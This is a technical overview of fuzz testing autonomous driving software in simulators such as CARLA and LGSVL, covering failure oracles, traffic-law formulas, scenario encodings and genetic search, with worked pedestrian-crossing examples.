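# Fuzz testing and failure analysis of autonomous driving systems in simulation

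## Driving simulators, the software they test and what fuzzing means

An automated driving system (ADS) is software that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into steering, braking and throttle commands. Its developers need to find out where it fails, but testing on public roads is slow, and every failure there puts someone at risk. *DynnPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that automated vehicles would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they are 20% safer than human drivers. A change to the software can require new evidence. Developers therefore connect the software to a simulated world, where crashes harm nobody and dangerous situations are as easy to stage as routine ones.

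Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, automates the choice of test situations. A program generates a traffic situation, runs the ADS in it, checks the result, then changes the situation and tries again, looking for runs in which the vehicle crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) shows an odd failure in which an ADS stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. A failed run in a simulator doesn't establish whether the run would fail again, whether a real vehicle would do the same, or whether the ADS was at fault. The answers depend heavily on what the simulator models and which software drives the vehicle.

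### One time step of a closed-loop run

In a simple test, the ego vehicle (the one the ADS drives) travels along a straight road, and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb starts to cross when the vehicle comes near. Three numbers describe the encounter: the ego speed $v$, the pedestrian's walking speed $w$, and the trigger distance $d$, which is the gap between the front of the vehicle and the pedestrian's crossing line when the pedestrian sets off. These numbers, together with the road, the weather, the signals and the ego vehicle's destination, make up a scenario, which is a full description of one test.

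A simulator advances such a scenario in small steps of time, often 0.05 seconds. At step $t$ the world has a state $s_t$: where everything is, how fast it moves, what colour the lights show. From that state the simulator computes what each sensor on the ego vehicle would register, for instance a camera image and a cloud of laser points. Call the result $o_t = R(s_t)$. The ADS takes $o_t$, combines it with whatever it has stored from earlier steps, and returns a command $a_t$ for steering, throttle and brake. Meanwhile the simulator or the test script works out the moves $u_t$ of the other road users. In the example it checks whether the vehicle has come within $d$ and, if so, moves the pedestrian forward by $0.05w$, which is 7.5 cm at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s. A physics engine then applies the command to the vehicle's wheels and body and produces the next state:

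$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

The cycle starts again from there. A run of 30 seconds contains 600 such steps.

The loop is closed because the command $a_t$ changes the state, and through it the next image that the ADS receives. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to distinguish closed-loop testing from feeding the software a fixed recording. In a recording, the filmed car drives on even if the ADS commands full braking, whereas in a closed loop, braking one step later changes every image that follows. Engineers call it software-in-the-loop testing when the real driving software runs in a simulated environment.

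In Cheng and colleagues' testing framework, each step is a single call to `run_step()`, which advances the simulation, returns the command and stores the internal logs of the ADS. A finished run produces a sequence of records, each containing the step number, the time, those logs, and the states of the ego vehicle, the other road users and the traffic lights. Any later judgement of the run starts from these records.

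Events within a step do not always follow the order the equation suggests. CARLA, the open-source simulator used in most of this research, has synchronous and asynchronous modes. According to the release notes of CARLA (2018) for version 0.8.0, the synchronous mode paused the simulation until all camera images were ready, while in the faster asynchronous mode an image could arrive up to two frames after the measurements it belonged to. At 20 frames per second, two frames last a tenth of a second, in which a vehicle at 10 m/s travels one metre. Such delays can contribute to making a scenario flaky, meaning that it passes on one run and fails on the next.

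### Modular and end-to-end driving software

Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware are the two modular systems that appear most often in fuzzing research. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divide such a system into five parts. Localization works out where the ego vehicle is. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. Prediction estimates where each object will go, including whether the pedestrian is about to step out. Planning computes a path and speed that avoid a collision, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

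Each part passes its result to the next in a form that people can read, so after a collision an engineer can check whether perception missed the pedestrian or planning braked too late. Testers can also skip perception and give the planner the simulator's own list of objects. This avoids rendering images, but such tests cannot reveal faults in perception.

An end-to-end system replaces some or all of this chain with a neural network that learns from examples of driving. Two such systems, InterFuser (2022) and TransFuser++ (2023), appear often in CARLA research. InterFuser combines the views of several cameras with laser data and predicts the points the vehicle should pass through. It also outputs a map of surrounding objects and the state of traffic lights and stop signs, which a hand-written safety controller uses to limit the speed. TransFuser++ also combines camera and laser data, and it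 predicts a path and a target speed, which conventional feedback controllers convert into pedal and steering commands. Neither system is strictly end-to-end, but both lack a separate prediction module that an engineer could check to see whether the system expected a pedestrian to cross, which makes failures harder to trace.

In 2025 Tang and colleagues tested only modular software because, they wrote, end-to-end models were not yet widely used in industry. The two kinds of software have since become harder to separate. Autoware 2.0, released on 2 November 2026, lets users choose between the older rule-based method and one in which a learned model proposes candidate paths, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導*, 2026). Nine days later TIER IV (2026), which leads Autoware's development, announced an end-to-end system that adapts to different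 maps and sensor arrangements. Training such a system now also takes little compute. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors and can be evaluated on six driving benchmarks with one command. Most published fuzzing results, however, concern older modular versions of Apollo or networks from 2022 and 2023.

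### CARLA, LGSVL and Webots

CARLA uses the Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, to render cities, highways and rural roads, and it simulates vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather. According to its introduction, CARLA is split into a server and clients. The server renders the sensor data, computes the physics and updates the world, which requires a powerful graphics card. Clients are Python or C++ programs that control the road users and the environment, and a fuzzer runs as one of these clients. A built-in traffic manager can drive the surrounding vehicles, and a recorder can replay a finished simulation.

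CARLA is in active development on two lines. The older line runs on Unreal Engine 4, and its latest release on CARLA's *Downloads* page is 0.9.16, from September 2025. The newer line began in December 2024 with version 0.10.0 on Unreal Engine 5.5. CARLA's current documentation covers version 1.0, on Unreal Engine 5.8, and names Autoware and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super as complete driving systems that run with it in closed loop. TIER IV (2026) announced its part in the Autoware connection on 17 November 2026. According to CARLA's list of announcements, the company Guardstrike released a bridge for Apollo in November 2022.

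Drivora gives access to 12 research driving systems, including modular, end-to-end and vision-language ones. Vision-language systems are networks that process text as well as images. Drivora's installation script requires the CARLA version that each system was made for, so people who still test older systems can't automatically use a new simulator release.

LGSVL, later called SVL Simulator, came from an LG Electronics research lab in America and runs on the Unity game engine. It models the sensors, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic in detail, and it can produce the lane-level maps that modular systems rely on. Its main attraction was that it worked with Apollo and Autoware.Auto, a branch of Autoware, with little extra effort. LG suspended active development as of 1 January 2022, with no further releases, bug fixes or reviews of outside contributions. According to the Autoware Foundation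 (2022) minutes for 19 January, LG had moved its engineers to areas that mattered more to its business. At the same meeting, a working group reported that it would stop developing Autoware.Auto, one of the two main systems LGSVL worked with, after the next release.

The end of development affects people who still use the program because its last version, 2021.3, depends on an LG web service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG said it would make a reasonable effort to keep that service running until at least 30 June 2022, and had no plans to publish its source code. The open-source project *SORA SVL* provides a substitute. The user downloads the maps and vehicles, starts a small server on their own computer and edits the simulator's configuration file to connect to this server instead of LG's. The substitute supports simulations that an outside program controls entirely,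 which is the mode a fuzzer needs, but it does not fix faults in the simulator itself.

Researchers have kept using LGSVL with Apollo anyway. Cheng and colleagues note that well-known fuzzers such as AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor were made for LGSVL and are hard to move elsewhere. Anyone who proposes a new method has to compare it with the old ones, and the easiest fair comparison is on the platform where those already work. LG's instructions only cover versions up to Apollo 6.0 and the development version of that time, so using a newer Apollo probably means adapting the connection by hand. In the 2026 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier fuzzers on LGSVL 2021.3 and Apollo 8.0, which dates from December 2022. They used CARLA only to check that their method also worked there, at a roundabout. Such experiments are adequate for comparing search methods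 but provide weak evidence about how current driving software behaves.

Webots is a general robot simulator rather than a driving simulator. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the popular tools for simulating industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars. It models rigid bodies, motors and common sensors, and comes with ready-made cars and road pieces. The user writes the program that drives the car, or connects one through ROS 2, a standard set of robotics software. Tests in Webots therefore tend to involve smaller controllers, such as those for lane keeping or emergency braking, rather than a full system like Apollo. The Swiss company Cyberbotics made Webots open source in 2018 and continued to publish releases, including R2025a.

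Three other platforms come up in later comparisons:

- BeamNG computes how a car's body bends and deforms, and researchers use it mainly to test lane keeping on generated roads.
- MetaDrive assembles random road networks and simplifies the graphics and physics so that runs go quickly.
- CommonRoad is a collection of scenarios and tools for testing motion planners alone, without any sensor images.

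CARLA, LGSVL and BeamNG are high-fidelity simulators, which model sensors or vehicle physics in detail. MetaDrive and CommonRoad are low-fidelity simulators, which sacrifice detail for speed. Afzal and colleagues cite studies in which simplified simulation still exposed many of the bugs in robot software. Every simulator has some reality gap, a difference between what it produces and what would happen in the corresponding real situation.

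### From fuzzing programs to fuzzing traffic

Fuzzing began with ordinary programs. In 1990 Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published an experiment in which they fed random characters to the standard utilities of several Unix systems. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. Later fuzzers chose their inputs less blindly. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, starts from valid example files, flips or copies some of their bytes, and records which branches of the program's code each new file reaches. It keeps the files that reach new branches, modifies them further, and discards the rest.

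Fuzzers for driving software follow this cycle. The fuzzer that Tang and colleagues describe starts with a collection of seed scenarios, which are existing scenarios used to make variants. These are different from a random seed, which is the number that fixes the output of a random number generator. The fuzzer picks a promising seed scenario, mutates it, runs the result in the simulator, and checks for failures. It keeps the new scenario if it came closer to a failure or showed something different. The rule for deciding whether a run passed is called the oracle, and the result is the verdict.

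The largest practical difference is how long each run takes. A fuzzer for a small program can manage a thousand executions per second, or about 43 million in 12 hours. If one traffic scenario takes a minute, 12 hours allow 720. Some of the 82 robotics developers whom Afzal and colleagues surveyed in 2019 complained that several full-resolution cameras made simulation impractically slow, and that speeding up the clock disrupted the simulated physics. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios completed in a given time grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators running in parallel, but ten simulators would still complete only about 7,200 in 12 hours.

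That is not enough to try every possibility, even for one pedestrian. Tang and colleagues distinguish three levels of description. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the ego vehicle". A logical scenario adds ranges for $v$, $w$ and $d$, and a concrete scenario gives each a single value, so that a simulator can run it. Twenty values for each of the three variables give 8,000 concrete scenarios, which take five and a half days to run at a minute each. A fourth variable with twenty values, such as fog density, raises that to 111 days.

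Failures also occupy a limited part of the space, and which part depends on the ADS. Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and travels at 10 m/s, and the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, starting 2 m to the side of the 2 m wide strip that the vehicle will sweep. The pedestrian is in that strip from 1.33 to 2.67 seconds after setting off. A vehicle that never brakes collides if any part of it is on the crossing line during that time, which happens for trigger distances between about 8.8 and 26.7 m. If the ADS instead brakes at 6 m/s², starting half a second after the pedestrian sets off, the vehicle needs $10 \times 0.5 + 10^2/(2 \times 6) \approx 13.3$ m to stop, and the dangerous range shrinks to about 6.8 to 13.3 m.

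Neither range contains the other. At a trigger distance of 8 m, the vehicle that never brakes passes before the pedestrian arrives, but the one that brakes is still on the crossing line when the pedestrian gets there. A tester therefore cannot infer one ADS's failures from another's, or assume that the more cautious ADS fails only where the other does.

With so few runs, a fuzzer also has to use information from the ones that pass. Code coverage, which worked well for AFL, provides little information here because a neural network executes nearly the same instructions whatever the image contains. Driving fuzzers instead use a fitness score that measures how close a run came to failing. In the pedestrian example, the score could be the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the vehicle during the run. A run in which the vehicle missed the pedestrian by 30 cm is then a better starting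 point for the next mutation than one in which it missed by 10 m.

The fuzzer has to change physical quantities and keep them within realistic limits. Most random bytes would not describe possible traffic, and a pedestrian who crosses at 15 m/s will produce collisions that reveal nothing about the ADS. Unlike a Unix utility that crashes on a bad file, the driving software keeps issuing commands normally after a collision, so the oracle has to detect the failure from the recorded positions and speeds.

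## How a simulated run is judged a failure

The simplest oracles compare one quantity from the record of a run with a limit. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) built a set of these for DriveFuzz, a fuzzer that tests Autoware and Behavior Agent, CARLA's own small driving program.

### Collisions, infractions and immobility

DriveFuzz checks every frame of the simulation and ends the run as soon as the ego vehicle fails in one of three ways:

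- **Collision:** a virtual sensor on the ego vehicle reports contact with any object, including pedestrians and buildings.
- **Infraction:** the vehicle exceeds the speed limit, strays out of its lane (a lane invasion) or runs a red light.
- **Immobility:** the vehicle stands still for more than 60 seconds, not counting legitimate stops such as waiting at a red light.

The choice of infractions follows American accident statistics. Speeding played a part in about 30% of fatal accidents in 2018, leaving the lane in 8.5% and running red lights in 4%. Immobility is included because a car that stops in the middle of a junction risks being hit. Checking for it also reveals faults that would never cause a crash on an empty street. At the foot of a steep slope, Autoware mistook the level road ahead for an obstacle and stopped permanently. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited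 indefinitely for them to turn green.

Kim and colleagues traced the failures they found to 34 bugs. The collision oracle detected 76% of these bugs in at least one run, and the infraction oracles detected 60%. Every bug that led to a lane invasion also led to a collision, but in different runs, depending on what was beside the road. A fuzzer with only a collision oracle would have detected these bugs only in runs where something was in the vehicle's way.

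Three of the 34 bugs were in CARLA itself. One of its maps listed a dead end as a usable lane, and the ego vehicle got stuck there behind some gas tanks. The immobility oracle correctly reported that the vehicle had stopped, but the ADS had only followed the map. A rule can also be too strict for the situation. Crossing a yellow line is normally an infraction, but it may be right when a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. Kim and colleagues therefore let the tester adjust the oracles for each ADS.

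### Measuring how close a run came to failing

The smallest distance to another road user, the fitness score in the earlier pedestrian example, does not account for speed. A car following another at a steady 5 m gets a worse score than a car 20 m from a stationary lorry and approaching it at 10 m/s.

Time-to-collision corrects for this. It is the time until contact if both road users keep their present speed and direction:

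$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s give a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. A car following another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so it has no finite time-to-collision. A fuzzer can use the lowest time-to-collision in a run as its score.

Two situations with the same time-to-collision can differ in danger. The braking vehicle in the pedestrian example needed 13.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it could stop before a stationary obstacle 20 m away. At 20 m/s it needs 43.3 m, so it cannot stop before an obstacle 40 m away, although the time-to-collision is 2 seconds in both cases. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, list several related measures, including time-to-react, which estimates how long the vehicle still has to respond.

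All these measures need another road user. DriveFuzz adds signs of poor driving that can appear on an empty road, which it takes from the vehicle's motion:

| Component | Condition for counting a frame |
|---|---|
| Hard acceleration (#ha) | forward acceleration of at least 0.6 g |
| Hard braking (#hb) | deceleration of at least 0.6 g |
| Hard turn (#ht) | steering wheel angle of at least 20, and sideways speed divided by that angle of at least 0.18 |
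| Oversteer (#os) | estimated level of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Understeer (#us) | estimated level of at least 0.4 on the same scale |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Oversteer means that the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the steering asks for. In understeer the front tyres slip and it turns less. DriveFuzz estimates both from the steering angle, forward speed, rate of rotation and sideways acceleration. It then adds up the frames and includes the minimum distance $md$, weighted by a coefficient $c$ that the tester chooses:

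$$\text{score} = -\left(\#ha + \#hb + \#ht + \#os + \#us + \frac{c}{md}\right)$$

The lower the score, the more promising the scenario, and DriveFuzz builds its next variants on the lowest-scoring one.

Because the formula counts frames, long manoeuvres have a large effect on the score. A vehicle that brakes from 10 m/s at 6 m/s² decelerates at 0.61 g for 1.67 seconds, which is 33 frames at 20 frames per second. If it stops half a metre from the pedestrian and $c$ is 1, the score is $-(33 + 2) = -35$. A vehicle that never brakes and misses the pedestrian by the same distance scores $-2$. With these settings, the search would rank the successful emergency stop above the near miss.

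The motion terms are useful in cases like one on a slippery puddle, where Behavior Agent's wheels spun without moving the car forward, the controller kept adding power, and the car shot off when it reached dry road. No other vehicle took part, so a score based on distance alone could not have guided the search. Kim and colleagues also ran DriveFuzz on Autoware for six hours with and without the score, three times each. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. But the 19 failures came from only three bugs, and the experiment used a single seed scenario, so the result is little evidence of whether the score uncovers more kinds of fault.

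Smooth driving can also hide a failure. If someone paints a false curved lane on a straight road, an ADS may follow it smoothly onto the pavement and keep a good score until it breaks a rule.

### Traffic laws as formulas

A vehicle that jumps every red light without hitting anything passes a collision oracle. DriveFuzz would catch it, but DriveFuzz checks for only three infractions, a small part of what the law requires. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) set out in *LawBreaker* to test an ADS against a national traffic code. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), U ("until") and N ("at the next step"), and most of them can be limited to a time interval. For example, F[0,2] (speed > 0.5) means that the speed will exceed 0.5 km/h at some point within the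 next two time steps.

The variables describe what a driver sees, such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a pedestrian with right of way is near, so the same formula works at every junction on every map. In earlier languages, the user had to name each traffic light and vehicle and rewrite the rule for each new scenario.

Chinese law allows vehicles that have crossed the stop line to continue on a yellow light. Sun and colleagues turned this into two requirements. A vehicle on the stop line when the light is yellow must be moving within two time steps. A vehicle that is within 3.5 units of distance (presumably metres) of the line but has not reached it must come practically to a halt within three time steps. None of these numbers is in the law. The second requirement applies regardless of speed, even to a vehicle that arrives at 10 m/s and needs more than 8 m to stop. Other testers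 could reasonably turn the same rule into different requirements and get different failures.

The logic also provides a distance to failure, called robustness. Take the rule "always stay more than 1 m away from other road users", and let $d(t)$ be the distance to the nearest one at time $t$. The rule is

$$\varphi = \text{G}\,(d > 1)$$

At each moment the margin is $d(t) - 1$. Since the rule must always hold, the worst moment decides:

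$$\rho(\varphi) = \min_t\,(d(t) - 1)$$

If the smallest distance in the run is 0.6 m, the robustness is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. The negative sign means the vehicle broke the rule, and the size is the margin, 40 cm. A run with a minimum distance of 1.1 m has a robustness of $+0.1$ and passes.

Longer formulas combine such margins. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the largest value in its time interval. A formula that combines a speed rule with a distance rule therefore compares kilometres per hour with metres, ignoring the units, and the quantity with the larger numerical range can distort the search unless the tester rescales it.

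LawBreaker uses the opposite sign. It negates the law and measures how close the run comes to satisfying the negation, so a value of zero or more means a violation, and the run above scores $+0.4$. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a vehicle that reaches 85 km/h under a rule requiring less than 80 scores $+5$. Negation also lets the program list the separate ways to break a law. The rule "always, if A or B, then C" fails if A occurs without C, or if B occurs without C. LawBreaker keeps a score for each possibility and keeps searching for those it has not yet produced. For example, it distinguishes a driver who hesitates at a yellow light from one who rushes.

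Sun and colleagues used the national regulations that implement China's road safety law. They expressed 57 of the 60 relevant rules as formulas but could test only 24, mainly because LGSVL's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. They ran Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 in LGSVL and gave both versions the true positions of surrounding objects, so the tests did not cover perception. They reran each violation at least three times to check that it recurred.

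Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the rules, and Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of the same 14. Some violations were dangerous, such as driving fast in heavy rain or fog, while others were merely obstructive, such as staying stopped at a green light.

Sun and colleagues tested the search itself on three scenarios: a T-junction with traffic lights, a road with slow and stationary vehicles to overtake, and a two-way road crossing with lights. For each scenario and version of Apollo, they ran four searches of 420 simulated runs each. Of the 5,040 runs for each version, 77 ended in accidents with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. They attribute the difference to a learned model in version 6.0 that drives more aggressively.

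The formulas contained 82 distinct ways to break the law. LawBreaker found between 16 and 25 of them on average, depending on the scenario and version, while random generation with the same number of runs found between 15 and 24. LawBreaker's advantage ranged from 0.75 to 4.75 violations, while single random searches on the same scenario differed by as much as 11. LawBreaker's results therefore came mostly from checking more laws, with little contribution from the guided search.

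These Apollo versions date from 2019 and 2020, but the approach has continued. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a newer tool, SLaFE, that uses a language model to translate traffic laws into structured constraints for a fuzzer. That should save much manual work, although someone still has to set thresholds, such as how quickly a car must move off at a yellow light.

### Comparing runs and comparing vehicles

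Often nobody can say in advance what the correct behaviour is. For example, it is hard to say exactly how fast a car should drive past a pedestrian in fog, but easier to say that it should drive no faster than in clear weather. Metamorphic testing relies on such relations between runs. The tester runs a scenario, changes it in a chosen way, runs it again, and checks whether the two runs satisfy the relation.

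Yousefizadeh and colleagues collected 13 relations from earlier research and applied them to InterFuser in CARLA. Five require the vehicle to slow by at least 20% when, for instance, a pedestrian appears at the roadside or night falls. The other eight require the steering angle to change by no more than one degree when the tester changes the fog, the rain or details of the vehicles.

The two runs soon drift apart in time, so the method first aligns the recordings so that matching events face each other. It then keeps only the stretch in which the relation should apply, such as the time when the pedestrian is close. For each matched pair of speeds $v_1$ (original run) and $v_2$ (changed run), the violation of the slowing rule is

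$$v_2 - 0.8\,v_1$$

If the vehicle drove at 10 m/s without a pedestrian and at 9 m/s with one, the value is $9 - 8 = 1$. The method averages these values and reports a violation if the average is above zero.

The average can hide a late reaction. Suppose the vehicle's speed is 10 m/s at three successive points in the original run, and 10, 10 and 2 m/s at those points in the changed run. The three values are 2, 2 and $-6$. Their average is negative, so the run passes, even though the vehicle did not slow down for the pedestrian at the first two points.

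A relation can also be wrong in some situations. One of the 13 requires the same steering around an obstacle of any size, but a wider obstacle may require a wider turn. Experts who reviewed the violations still judged most of them to be real safety risks. The method is suited to finding faults that do not yet cause a crash, such as unnecessary hard braking, but each verdict requires two simulations instead of one.

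Testers can also judge failures without a full description of good driving by letting the ADS drive every vehicle. In most tests, the other cars follow a script and may hit the ego vehicle through no fault of the ADS. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented DoppelTest, which runs several copies of Apollo 7.0 in one scenario. If two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake.

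DoppelTest needs no separate simulator. A coordinating program reads each copy's own position, direction and speed, and passes them to the other copies as if their sensors had detected the vehicle. This is cheap, but it bypasses perception entirely. The runs still need ordinary oracles, and Huai and colleagues used four:

- a moving vehicle touches another road user;
- a moving vehicle crosses the stop line at a red light;
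- a vehicle crosses a stop sign's line without first coming to a complete stop close to it;
- Apollo returns no route although a legal one exists.

In 240 hours on a map of one Californian street, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers checked them by hand and discarded 42 in which a scripted pedestrian had walked into a slow vehicle that had the right of way. The other 123 fell into eight types of bug. In the largest group, 41 cases, Apollo reacted too late to another road user's change of direction and collided with it. A random test with one copy of Apollo and scripted traffic produced 1,109 collisions in the same time, and the researchers blamed none of them on Apollo.

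One failure required three copies of the ADS. A vehicle pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car, met a second vehicle and halted on the centre line to let it by. The second vehicle treated the first as a parked obstacle, pulled out around it and also got stuck. The first then moved back into its own lane and hit the car it had passed, which had meanwhile set off. Using their own framework, Cheng and colleagues found a less severe case in which three vehicles running the same ADS blocked one another and none could continue.

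The method is limited because copies of the same driving system also share its driving behavior. If every copy leaves too small a gap but predicts that the others will do the same, they may drive safely together and still be dangerous among human drivers.

### Missed collisions and movable limits

Kim and colleagues tested their oracles by provoking each type of failure 100 times. The oracles missed only four failures, all lane invasions, because of a known fault in a CARLA sensor. However, they tested the collision oracle by sending a fast vehicle straight at the ego vehicle, which is about the easiest collision to detect.

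*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looks for collisions that CARLA's collision detector misses. CARLA keeps a bounding box for every road user, an invisible block that encloses its body. ICSFuzz calculates how far the boxes of the ego vehicle and the other road user overlap. If the overlap reaches a set threshold while the detector reports nothing, ICSFuzz records a missed collision.

ICSFuzz starts its search from situations that are certain to end in a crash, because a missed collision is likely to resemble a detected one. Fu and colleagues used accident studies to choose six: following a car, following a bicycle, changing lanes, crossing a junction, and driving towards a walking or a standing pedestrian. ICSFuzz then makes small changes to the distance at which the ego vehicle alters its course, its speed afterwards, and its direction. After a set number of runs without a collision,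 it moves on.

In 36 hours, ICSFuzz found 473 missed collisions of ten types. DriveFuzz, with the same overlap check in place of its own collision oracle, found 12 of three types in the same time. Most types involved only a light graze, often at a corner of the car, but in one the ego vehicle hit a bicycle from behind and sent it flying, and CARLA reported no collision. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases and soon fixed some of them.

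The tests covered only one simulator, CARLA 0.9.13, so they do not show whether others have the same fault. ICSFuzz deliberately searched for missed collisions, so its figure of 473 does not measure how often ordinary tests miss one. The 12 that DriveFuzz came across are a better guide, and they suggest that the problem is uncommon but real. The overlap check can also be wrong, because a box around a bicycle includes a lot of empty space. A small overlap may therefore be a near miss, and the result depends on the threshold. Running both checks and examining the cases where they disagree would be an easy precaution.

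Even when every measurement is right, the choice of threshold can determine whether a run counts as a failure. Of DoppelTest's 123 failures, 33 were rolling stops, in which Apollo slowed to about 0.2 m/s at a stop sign but did not fully stop. The oracle required a speed of exactly zero. LawBreaker's formulas count any speed below 0.5 km/h (0.14 m/s) as stopped, and by that standard all 33 would probably still fail. With a limit of 0.3 m/s they would pass, and the same recordings would contain 90 failures of seven types.

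## How fuzzers encode, mutate and select scenarios

A fuzzer can only find failures in scenarios that its encoding can express. It can store the pedestrian crossing as a vector of ego speed $v$, walking speed $w$ and trigger distance $d$, such as (10, 1.5, 16), which is easy to change and to combine with another vector. But changing these three values can't add a second pedestrian or make the road slippery.

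### Vectors, lists, roads and programs

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a longer vector to describe how nearby vehicles drive. Kim and colleagues, who read AV-Fuzzer's source code, explain that it divides a scenario into five time slices and gives each of two vehicles a target speed and a manoeuvre in each slice. The manoeuvre is to go straight or change to the left or right lane. This allows $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of manoeuvres, not counting differences in speed. But the two vehicles always start from the same positions, and the vector doesn't include pedestrians or weather.

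DriveFuzz describes a scenario as a tuple (map, mission, actors, puddles, weather). The mission is the ego vehicle's start and destination. Each actor is a vehicle or pedestrian with its own start, destination, speed and path. It either obeys all traffic rules, carries out a fixed series of manoeuvres, heads straight for its destination regardless of what is in between, or stands still. A puddle has a position, a size and a friction value, and eight numbers describe the weather. Actors and puddles are lists, so a scenario can grow during the search. The tester can restrict the search to one kind of change, such as changes to puddles when the motion controller is the main interest.

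A richer description needs mutations that respect the meaning of each entry. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, worked directly on the text files in which LGSVL stores its tests. Their fuzzer, ASF, leaves the map and the ego vehicle's journey alone and changes the rest with four operators:

- add a small amount to a number, such as a vehicle's position, or subtract it;
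- flip a traffic light to another colour, or mirror a vehicle's position about the centre of the test area;
- replace a value with a random one from a permitted range;
- insert another road user along the ego vehicle's route.

Fuzzers test a lane-keeping system by varying the road. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) cites AsFault, a program that generates road networks and uses a genetic algorithm to find those on which such a system drives unsafely. The encoding in these tests describes the road's segments and curves, and there may be no other traffic.

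In Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, a short program describes a family of scenarios. The program might place a car in any lane of a map and a pedestrian on the pavement 8 to 25 m ahead of it, facing the road, with a walking speed drawn from a bell curve centred on 1.4 m/s. Each run generates one concrete scenario. Because the positions are relative, the same program also works on other roads, where fixed coordinates could put the pedestrian inside a building. A tester can also add requirements, such as a clear view of the pedestrian from the car at the start, and Scenic discards any scenario that breaks them.

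### Rejecting impossible scenes

Every fuzzer needs a filter like this, because random changes soon put two cars in the same place. DriveFuzz requires all actors to start at least a few metres apart and clear of buildings and traffic lights. If a new actor breaks this rule, DriveFuzz tries another random position. It needed 300 attempts per scenario on average and 2,000 in an extreme case. These attempts take little time because they happen before the simulation starts, and everything DriveFuzz does outside the simulator took only 6% of its running time. It also loads the whole scene before the ego vehicle moves off, so that no actor suddenly appears in front of it.

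To keep movements realistic, Kim and colleagues capped other vehicles at 20 mph and pedestrians at 6 mph. The caps prevent some collisions that the tested vehicle could not avoid, but they also exclude normal highway traffic, so the fuzzer misses any fault that appears only when another vehicle approaches quickly. Any validity rule carries this risk because it removes scenes based on a guess about what matters.

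A stricter filter can make a failure more convincing. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for arrangements of bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects that confuse Apollo's perception. They took their placement rules from public guidelines and waste companies' instructions, so a failure can't be dismissed on the grounds that the objects should not have been there. For instance, a fixed object must stand more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes, and a tall tree more than 2.5 m from a drain. Ten positions with ten possible objects each still allow ten billion arrangements. In LGSVL, their fuzzer led Apollo to break 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test. Apollo mostly hesitated or failed to set off, but one arrangement of bins led it to mistake a red light for green.

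### One generation of pedestrian crossings

Most driving fuzzers improve their scenarios with a genetic algorithm, which treats each scenario as an individual in a population and creates new ones from the most promising. A small example with two pedestrian crossings shows the steps. It uses the ADS from the earlier example, which starts to brake at 6 m/s² half a second after the pedestrian sets off and therefore needs $0.5v + v^2/12$ metres to stop. The score is the smallest distance between vehicle and pedestrian, which the fuzzer tries to minimise.

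1. The fuzzer draws an initial sample of random vectors $(v, w, d)$: A = (10, 1.5, 16) and B = (12, 1.2, 24).
2. It runs both. In A the vehicle stops 2.7 m short of the pedestrian, in B 6 m short.
3. It selects parents. A larger population would give low scorers a better chance, but here both take part.
4. It crosses them over by swapping everything after the first number, which gives (12, 1.5, 16) and (10, 1.2, 24).
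5. It mutates the children by adding a random amount to $d$, here +3 and −3. The results are C = (12, 1.5, 19) and D = (10, 1.2, 21).
6. It runs the children and scores them.
7. It keeps the two best of the four, C and A, as the next population.

| Scenario | $v$ (m/s) | $w$ (m/s) | $d$ (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.5 | 16 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| B | 12 | 1.2 | 24 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
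| C | 12 | 1.5 | 19 | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 1.2 | 21 | 13.3 | 7.7 |

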